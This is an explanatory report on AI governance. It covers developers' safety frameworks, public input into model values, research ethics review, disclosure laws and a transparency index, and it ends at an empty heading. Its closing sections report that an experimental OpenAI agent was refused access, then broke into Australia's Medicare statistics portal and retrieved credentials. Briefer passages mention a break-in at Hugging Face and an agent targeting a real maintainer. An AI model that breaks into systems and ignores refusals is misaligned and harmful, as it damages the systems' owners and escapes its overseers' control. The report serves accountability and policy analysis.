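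Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old policy set out the safeguards needed at each level of capability to keep risk acceptable, and included a commitment to pause. Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation as reasons.

Anthropic (2026) also explained that the thresholds had been harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. Longer laboratory studies did not clearly show that the risk was high either, and by the time they finished, more powerful models had appeared. Anthropic added that some safeguards were beyond what any single company could provide. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that the strongest protection against theft of model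 weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now sets public goals in place of hard commitments, grades its own progress, and publishes risk reports every three to six months.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its word, and now expect it to make some effort on safety but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. Anthropic's reasoning follows from the collective action problem, but that problem was already known in 2023. A promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before reaching the levels at which keeping it would have been hardest.

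Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its policy, which helps readers judge whether a change corrects the policy or weakens it, though the two are often difficult to tell apart. In the policy's first year, the company missed a three-month testing deadline by three days. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, when it first applied a stricter tier of safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the tier's security had to withstand. On 10 February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. It clarified the research threshold in April, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists another update to it. Each change may have been sensible, but the thresholds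 have tended to move as models got close to them.

Some revisions have strengthened the policy. Since April 2026, Anthropic's trust has been able to ask for outside review of a risk report and to approve the company's choice of reviewer.

Anthropic has also kept the option of pausing, but no rule forces it to. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic concluded it would not need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Days later OpenAI announced its pause. In November Anthropic did stop the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It started that pause on its own judgement and can end it the same way.

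### Ethics washing

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 52 members included only a few ethicists. In 2019 he wrote that the group had set out to name "red lines", such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens, but softened them under pressure from members close to industry. He called the result ethics washing. In his view, companies encourage ethical debate to delay or prevent effective laws.

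Later events only partly support his view. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, with a ban on some kinds of social scoring, so the guidelines did not prevent a law. But the act excludes military uses, and the group's ethical work may have delayed the act, though nobody can measure by how much.

Defenders of voluntary frameworks reply that publishing commitments helps critics hold companies to them. Wang and colleagues could score 16 companies only because those companies had made their promises public. Journalists noticed Google's change because the earlier list was available for comparison. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of its old goals. One goal was to become better than its paid outside testers at finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters by January 2027. Anthropic declared the goal met in October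 2026. Readers can compare that claim with the original goal, although Anthropic did the measuring itself.

The law can make such texts enforceable, as California's act does, but OpenAI chose its Frontier Governance Framework as the document the act would cover. OpenAI (2026) says that practices going beyond the law remain in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also meets the legal requirements through a separate document. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reviews the Frontier Governance Framework at least once every 12 months, and those who can propose changes include its head of safety systems, chief information security officer and general counsel.

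Under this arrangement, the more ambitious promises may carry the weaker penalties. This is a predictable result of the law, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to make them modest. A legislature could instead write the thresholds itself, but it would then have to revise them as quickly as Anthropic does.

The charge of ethics washing is strongest against texts that have never required a sacrifice from their authors. The safety frameworks do better on this test than the general principles. OpenAI cited its framework when it paused work on Astra, and Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against weapons requests. But a framework that its author can rewrite at the critical moment gives outsiders little assurance about the next decision.

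### Whose values count

Nearly everyone who approved the texts described above worked for an AI company or a government. Jobin and colleagues found no guidelines from African or South American countries except through international organisations. A few projects have tried to involve the public. The best documented is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project in 2023.

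The researchers recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries. Polis, the software they used, sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. It then gave each statement a score that was roughly the product of the shares of each group that agreed with it.

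Multiplying in this way favours statements that both groups support. Suppose one group has 800 people and the other 200. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has 84% support overall but scores 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement with 75% support in both groups scores 0.56, so it ranks higher despite having less support overall.

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues rewrote the public's best statements as instructions for choosing between two answers, and used them to train a model. For comparison, they trained a second model on principles written by Anthropic's staff. About half the ideas in the two sets overlapped. The models were about equally good at language, mathematics and being helpful without causing harm, but the publicly guided one showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, including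 race, disability and age. The experiment had little effect on Anthropic's product, though. Anthropic identified one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, that it added to the constitution for Claude 3 in March 2024. Its own staff then led the writing of the 2026 constitution.

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that tested ways of consulting the public. It then ran a pilot study of more than 1,000 users for the February 2025 Model Spec, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. *Collective alignment* describes a larger exercise that August, in which over 1,000 people from several countries read requests on contentious subjects, ranked a model's possible answers, and explained their rankings. OpenAI had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. It then studied where people and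 the Spec disagreed, and turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes.

Participants mostly agreed with the Spec. OpenAI adopted some of the changes, put off others and rejected a few. This gave the public more influence over a working document than Anthropic's experiment had, but OpenAI chose the questions and made the final decisions. It invited public comments again on the October 2026 version.

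Citizens' assemblies let people discuss a subject before they give an opinion. In November 2023, Connected by Data, a British campaign group, brought 11 randomly selected people to the events around the government's AI safety summit, where they heard from experts and wrote seven recommendations. Belgium's government convened 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends in early 2024. They learned about AI, questioned specialists, and agreed on messages for European policymakers. By then, governments and the European Parliament had reached a deal on the AI Act, so the panel could influence how officials carried out the act but had little chance to change its contents. Neither panel's advice was binding.

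Small panels often miss small minorities. A group that makes up 1% of the population has a 55% chance of having no member on a randomly drawn panel of 60. Organisers can reserve places, but only for the characteristics they think of. Surveys of 1,000 people avoid this problem, but participants spend minutes on questions that a panel discusses for days. A thousand Americans are also a narrow base for rules that govern AI conversations across the world.

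Seeking consensus also leaves the most divisive questions unsettled. In Anthropic's project, neither a statement putting the common good ahead of individual rights nor one putting individual liberty ahead of collective welfare had enough support across the groups to be included. A model still has to respond when a user asks about taxes or vaccination, so its answers to such questions will come from the company's own staff or the training data.

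Some people object to putting technical risk to a vote, because sixty randomly selected people can't tell whether a model is able to break into a hardened operating system, and a majority might approve a danger it doesn't understand. That is a good reason to leave the testing to experts, but a weaker reason to let them define severe harm. Whether the threshold should be 50 deaths or thousands isn't a technical question, and neither is how many forbidden requests in a hundred may get through, once somebody has explained what might follow. Lay people would need that explanation from somebody other than the company selling the model. Juries already decide whether conduct was reasonable after hearing experts on both sides, including in cases involving medicines and aircraft.

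## Ethical review of research before it is done or published

People who want AI researchers to review one another's plans often point to biologists in the 1970s, who also had to decide how much risk to accept in work that few outsiders understood. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from the virus SV40 into a common gut bacterium. The virus made hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and some scientists feared that it could cause cancer in people. As Cobb (2025) recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, an alarmed colleague telephoned Berg to ask why he wanted to do the experiment. Berg dismissed the worry, then talked to friends and dropped the experiment a few months later. This informal review worked only because the colleague had heard about the plan.

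### Asilomar in 1975 and 2017

In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The following February, about 140 researchers met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to resume.

Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed to resume most research on recombinant DNA, provided that containment matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered every time they left. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that could barely multiply outside a laboratory. For example, copying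 random pieces of monkey DNA required weakened bacteria and a laboratory of the second-highest level, because the DNA might contain hidden viruses. The participants deferred a few experiments, such as copying genes for toxins.

The organisers expected to misjudge some risks, so they wanted the rules to start strict and change with the evidence. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants, and it relaxed them over the following years. AI companies' safety frameworks take the same approach. Anthropic modelled the safety levels in its first policy on those for biological laboratories. But AI developers have no equivalent of the weakened bacterium, because a stolen model works just as well on someone else's computers.

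The conference considered a narrow question, partly because of who was there. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, notes that few women attended and nobody came from China or the Global South. The participants did not discuss biological weapons, although members of the Soviet delegation were involved in a secret weapons programme. Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, did not attend. A few weeks earlier, Berg had learned that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. If this had become public, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

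Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that this kind of self-regulation secures scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually breeds distrust. It can also change what the public debates. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, public debate in the early 1970s centred on how far people should alter human nature, but after Asilomar it moved to laboratory safety and regulation. *Asilomar Goes Underground* describes how the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, took up those questions itself, first considering a ban on the research and then adopting its own strict rules.

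In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers to the same conference centre, where they agreed on 23 Asilomar AI Principles. Each principle needed the support of 90% of participants, which favoured general wording. One principle required "strict safety and control measures" for AI that improves itself, but did not name any. The 1975 conference on recombinant DNA had specified particular precautions, including showers for laboratory staff.

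Another of the 2017 principles promoted cooperation, trust and transparency among developers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration*, the computer scientist Susan Craw wondered how this would work in competing companies. Shahar Avin, who studies extreme risks, thought open publication was becoming an industry norm, but later developments have supported Craw's doubt more than Avin's view.

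### Restraint over mirror life

Mirror bacteria would be made of molecules that are mirror images of those in all known organisms. In December 2024, 38 scientists urged that nobody make them without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, explain that immune systems depend on the handedness of molecules, so mirror bacteria might cause fatal infections in many species, including humans. Some of the 38 had wanted to build such organisms. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, they included recipients of a $3 million US government grant from 2019 to design and build mirror cells.

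Two of the scientists later wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, still found no known group working on it in July 2026. The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington was less alarmed, and told Scientific American (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that mirror bacteria would compete badly and probably not survive well.

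The 38 would allow work on individual mirror-image proteins, which could make long-lasting drugs, but would prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists would set an earlier limit and not allow anyone to make a mirror ribosome, the mirror version of the machinery with which a cell builds proteins. The two scientists in Think Global Health want laws and funding rules as well, because self-restraint won't stop somebody who intends harm.

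Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* contrasts this episode with AI. The contrast is fair, but the biologists gave up very little, because the technology was at least a decade away and they expected few benefits they could not get by other means. AI companies would be giving up products that already bring in tens of billions of dollars a year.

### Making funding depend on review

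Most research never causes public alarm, so any review of it has to be routine. In the United States, institutional review boards already approve studies involving people. They were created to protect participants after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which government researchers left Black men untreated for decades. Under US rules, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A team that trains a face-recognition system on existing photographs may therefore need no approval, whatever police might later do with it.

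Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how Stanford University tried to fill this gap with its Ethics and Society Review. Applicants for grants from a Stanford AI institute write a short statement on the harm their project could do to society, to particular groups and to the wider world, and explain how they will design the project to reduce it. The institute first selects proposals on merit. At least two panellists, including one who knows the field and one from a different discipline, then read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and asks some applicants to respond. The institute doesn't release the money until the review is complete, but it keeps the final decision.

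One team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work, and recognised that oppressive employers or governments could use them for surveillance. The team promised to take privacy seriously, but the panel found this too vague. After a meeting, the researchers committed to explaining the system's privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper on the project. The panel accepted this, although manufacturers could still leave the protections out.

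In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, asked 16 applicants to respond, and eventually supported all 41 proposals. Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 smaller grants. Among those who replied, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. A third of those surveyed did not reply, and some had applied partly because of the review, so the results are probably biased in the review's favor. The panel may have supported every proposal because it fixed the problems early or because it was too lenient, and the survey can't show which.

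By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), which awards the grants. The most common risk was bias, which arose in 80% of the projects, followed by deliberate misuse in 61%. In one project, researchers building a model to predict the toxicity of new chemicals realised that others could use it to find poisons. The panel pressed them for stronger precautions than guidance on proper use. The researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the panel, which began to develop a framework on the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

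### Review at the point of publication

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, addressed ethics at the publication stage by requiring authors to discuss their work's possible good and bad effects on society. Some said their work had no foreseeable societal consequence, according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). Reviewers could also refer papers to ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), by Carina Prunkl and colleagues, reports that the advisers examined 13 papers, of which NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on conditions. The conference had received more than 9,000 submissions. NeurIPS later replaced the statements with a checklist that still covers negative effects, according to *AI Ethics Statements* (2021).

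Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, studied what authors do after reviewers flag their papers for ethics review at ICLR, another leading AI conference. The number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, partly because the conference grew several times over. The researchers found 446 flagged papers that were rejected by or withdrawn from ICLR and later reappeared elsewhere.

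In 217 of these, the authors had changed nothing related to the concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed how they discussed it. Only 76, or 17%, had changed their methods or procedures, for instance by removing personal identifiers or obtaining consent. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped the concessions after rejection. One of the three authors who agreed to an interview called peer review "really about an editorial process".

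The study may understate the effect of review because it could not track abandoned projects and excluded papers that ICLR accepted. Some flags were probably mistaken, and in those cases the authors were right to keep their methods. Even so, 83% is a high share to leave the flagged methods unchanged. Nishi and colleagues suggest that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and that conferences review plans before researchers collect data.

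### What researchers hold back

Researchers can also do the work but limit what they publish. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for spam and disinformation. Within weeks, according to Axios' *AI's uneasy coming of age* (2019), computer scientists were debating whether researchers should publish potentially dangerous work. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had built a comparable model with about $50,000 of computing, so staged release had given people only a few months to study the risk.

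Secrecy makes results harder to check, because outsiders cannot repeat an experiment without the data and code. Nor can they easily work out why a model deceives people without examining its training. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed neither the model's size nor its training data, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

The leading American companies now usually publish test results but keep their training methods and their best models' weights private. They sometimes delay or restrict access to a model they consider dangerous, as Anthropic did with Mythos in 2026. Several Chinese developers publish weights, which lets independent researchers study a model in detail but means nobody can recall it.

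As a compromise, security researchers tell a product's maker about a flaw privately and publish after allowing time for a repair. Andy Zou and colleagues did this in 2023 after they found strings of text that bypassed chatbots' safety training. This approach works less well for AI because developers can rarely remove a weakness from a model as cleanly as programmers can fix a faulty line of code.

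### Ethics boards inside companies

A frontier developer doesn't need a Stanford grant or a place at a conference, so unless the law requires a review, the company decides whether anyone reviews its research. Some technology companies have appointed outside ethics boards, and each company has to settle which decisions its board will consider, who will sit on it, what information it will see, and whether the company must follow its advice.

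Google announced an eight-member council in March 2019 to advise it on subjects such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met. The company had chosen the members itself, so it had no agreed procedure to cite when people objected to one of them.

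Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had a better-established ethics board. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In May 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, later that month, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Within days, Axon paused the project and nine board members resigned. The board had considered the right subject and had the information it needed, but Axon was free to ignore its advice, and the members' only real power was to object in public.

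A binding vote would require a company to give up some control, which few have done. Board safety committees can overrule managers, but their members are directors, who also have to look after the business. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within some AI developers, may learn more than Axon's advisers did but still be unable to stop anything.

### When AI agents run the experiments

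Review committees usually assume that a person writes a plan and then carries it out. An AI agent can choose each experiment after seeing the result of the last, and run hundreds before anyone reads a report.

In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI and its university partners had their system, the AI Scientist, produce three papers almost entirely by itself, and submitted them to an ICLR workshop. One scored well enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. An ethics board at the University of British Columbia had approved the experiment, but its job was to protect the human reviewers, not to consider wider questions about automating research. Reviewers have also begun to use AI to write their reviews. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that about 21% of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference were written entirely by AI.

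The UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026 fell into a similar gap. A committee that protects human subjects would probably have found no human subjects in the plan, yet an agent targeted a real software maintainer. A reviewer who considered people outside the test could have asked about internet access and live monitoring.

Approving every experiment separately would be impractical. If AI agents proposed 1,000 a week and two people spent an hour on each, the developer would need 50 full-time reviewers. The biologists at Asilomar avoided this problem by setting rules for classes of experiment. A developer could likewise let agents run small experiments without approval on computers that have no internet access, require a named person to approve any change to the training of its strongest models, and defer some experiments. The developer would need software to enforce these limits, because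 an agent that sorted its own experiments could put a dangerous one in the wrong class.

### Delay, box-ticking and moving elsewhere

Ethical review delays research. The recombinant DNA pause lasted about seven months but set biologists back little, and by 1982 regulators had approved insulin made by engineered bacteria. A frontier AI developer's lead over its rivals may be shorter than seven months. Stanford limited the delay by reviewing only proposals that had already been selected on merit and asking fewer than half of the applicants to respond.

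Dawson, Lignou and colleagues argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (2019) that ethics approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers, and propose adding a review after the work is done. Nishi and colleagues' results support the "tick box" claim. Stanford planned to re-examine each project every year, when researchers report on their grants. Researchers who expect a later check have more reason to keep their promises, though the check can't undo a harmful release.

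Some authors complain that their reviewers do not understand the work. Conferences can match reviewers to subjects more carefully, but many people who understand frontier AI work for the companies whose research needs review. Cambridge avoided a similar problem in 1976 by asking a panel of eight residents, none of them a molecular biologist, whether to allow recombinant DNA research. The panel heard from scientists on both sides over several months, then recommended allowing the research with extra safeguards.

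The most serious objection to review is that people can take their work to a place without it, as a rejected author takes a paper to another conference. Cambridge's strict rules did not drive biotechnology away. Biogen, a biotechnology company, wanted to stay near its scientists there, so it needed the city's permission. In June 1982, while Biogen was negotiating with the city to grow engineered bacteria at 100 times the permitted scale, a technician at its Cambridge laboratory poured five gallons of them down a sink. Biogen's president tested water from the sewers and answered city officials' questions. An AI developer can rent computers in another country far more easily than Biogen could have moved its laboratory, so a city or a university has much less power over it.

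## What developers disclose, and when

Cambridge could question Biogen in 1982 because the city knew that the laboratory existed and roughly what it was growing. People outside a frontier AI developer know much less about its work, and most of what they know comes from the developer. Anyone who wants to hold the developer to its duties needs to know which documents it publishes, what they leave out, and how long they take to appear.

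### The documents and their readers

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model on its tests, risks and safeguards. It grew out of the "model card", a short label that Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2019 to state what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Some system cards now run to hundreds of pages. Business customers can use them to find a model's weak points before building on it, as the software firm in the pharmacy example should have done. Outside researchers can check a card against their own tests. Cards from different companies are harder to compare because each developer chooses most of its own tests.

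A system card comes out with the model, which is too late to warn anyone about what the model did in training. For example, no card was due when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Risk reports like Anthropic's partly fill this gap because they can discuss models that only staff use. Regulators and investors probably get the most from these reports because they deal with the company as a whole.

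A safety framework is most useful when read with the other documents. A journalist who knows what OpenAI promised to do at the "Critical" level can check the system card for evidence that it did so.

Companies are more reluctant to describe their training data and computing power. Authors want to know whether a company copied their books, and researchers who find a bias in a model may be able to trace it to the data. Regulators need the computing figure because it often determines which developers the law covers. If a company withholds the figure, others can't easily check whether the law applies to it.

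Readers of an incident report need different information at different times. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital needs to know within hours, in enough detail to fix the vulnerability. Other developers can wait a few weeks, but they need to know why the model did it so that they can look for the same behaviour in their own models. The public may be satisfied with a blog post two months later.

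### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that this can form part of a system card, so companies can meet much of the duty with a document they were already publishing. According to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment every three months of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The act also forbids materially false statements about such risks. As in OpenAI's legal framework, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

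California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the limit falls to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Few incidents count, however. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and theft or alteration of a model's weights if somebody is hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

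An incident report under the California Legislature's *SB 53* must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the requirements CounselStack reproduces. The public does not see these reports because *SB 53* exempts them from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary.

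New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is not yet in force. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that bring it close to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Department of Financial Services, which normally supervises banks and insurers, will write the detailed rules and enforce them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A developer can meet the Act's duty to report incidents by reporting to federal authorities instead, if New York's regulator accepts the federal rule as equivalent (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

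The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models and places extra duties on developers of the most capable ones. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though it must still obey the act. Under the code, a developer gives the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of its riskiest models, while the public may get only a summary. The act separately requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

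| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The same | 10^25 operations for the extra duties |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
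| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives the New York deadline and penalties. OpenAI's revenue is over $40 billion a year, so it takes in $1 million in about 13 minutes, whereas 3% of its revenue would be $1.2 billion. The American fines alone are too small to deter a large developer, but a finding that a company had lied about catastrophic risk could hurt it in other ways, particularly with investors.

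Enforcement has barely begun. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing a programming model without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI denied this. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Both claims rest on much older and broader laws than SB 53. No court has tested the allegations.

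### Scoring what companies publish

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured disclosure since 2023 with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They ask 100 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators, about each company's flagship model. The questions cover how the company built the model, what the model can do and what risks it carries, and how people use it after release. Each yes earns a point. The newest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies:

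| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 |

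The fall in the average from 58 to 41 overstates the change. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the researchers made several indicators stricter in 2025 and that four companies were new to the index: DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which averaged about 22. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell less, from about 55 to 49. But IBM's score rose sharply, and the average for the other eight fell from 54 to about 44. The stricter indicators must account for some of that drop, but they can't easily explain why Meta lost 29 points while Amazon lost two.

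Companies that took part in the 2025 index also scored higher. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* reports that the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while the six whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. Open companies may be more willing to take part, or a company may score better when it can point to its own disclosures and add new ones. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, because the industry as a whole has little reason to be open or secretive. IBM's score of 95 supports this, but IBM does not compete at the frontier, so it gives away less by publishing its methods.

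The index measures how much a company discloses, and a high score is not evidence that the disclosures are true or that the model is safe. A point for publishing energy use counts as much as a point for publishing a test of dangerous abilities. The index also examines only one released model per company, which for OpenAI in 2025 was o3. It would not have helped the Australian government when an unreleased OpenAI model entered its health statistics portal in June 2026.

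### The Medicare breach

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

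At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server. It retrieved files and wrote some of its own, and neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed at the time. The portal holds totals, not patients' records, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached anyone's medical history.

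OpenAI reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face break-in, and its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. Early on 10 September, Canberra time, the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after OpenAI's email, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 24 September. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that he said the agent had met blocks telling it "no" and "didn't accept no for an answer".

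OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. An error in its email weakens that explanation. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but eighteen days later it said in a public apology that the model had retrieved some.

OpenAI probably chose the inbox because of a rule written for another situation. In its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, OpenAI says it will generally use the recipient's procedure for reporting security flaws, and prefers security email addresses. Researchers normally do this when they find a bug in somebody else's software. But here OpenAI's own system had broken in, and the agency had to investigate the break-in as well as repair a flaw.

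### What a deadline would have changed

The breach remained secret from the public for 97 days. OpenAI took 54 of those days to find it, and 29 more to tell Services Australia. The government took another 14 to announce it. A deadline that runs from discovery could have shortened only the 29 days in the middle. If OpenAI had discovered the breach on 12 August, the existing rules would have produced these dates:

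| Rule | Deadline | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 15 August | No, because the law starts in 2027 and its definition of an incident is narrow |
| EU code, 5 days for a serious cyberattack | 17 August | Doubtful, because the model was not on the European market |
| California, 15 days | 27 August | Probably not, because nobody was hurt and no catastrophe was near |
| OpenAI's later policy, 6 or 12 business days | 20 or 28 August | Perhaps not, because complex cases have no deadline |

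Even if a reporting rule had applied, the report might not have reached Australia. California can share incident reports with its own officials and the federal government, but SB 53 does not require it to alert a foreign government. To help Australia, a rule would have to require developers to notify the victim directly.

Better monitoring would have saved more time than any reporting deadline. OpenAI says its present systems would have detected the agent's activity and called in staff immediately. If so, Canberra could have learned of the activity in June under a 72-hour reporting rule.

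The company has also changed its mind about waiting to disclose breaches. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said OpenAI had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He also said the company would support mandatory breach reporting. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that, the week before, OpenAI had told New South Wales about a different hack within 48 hours. A partial report can contain mistakes, as the September email did, so a reporting rule should also require corrections. The EU code does this by asking for follow-up reports.

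### OpenAI's list of misbehaving agents

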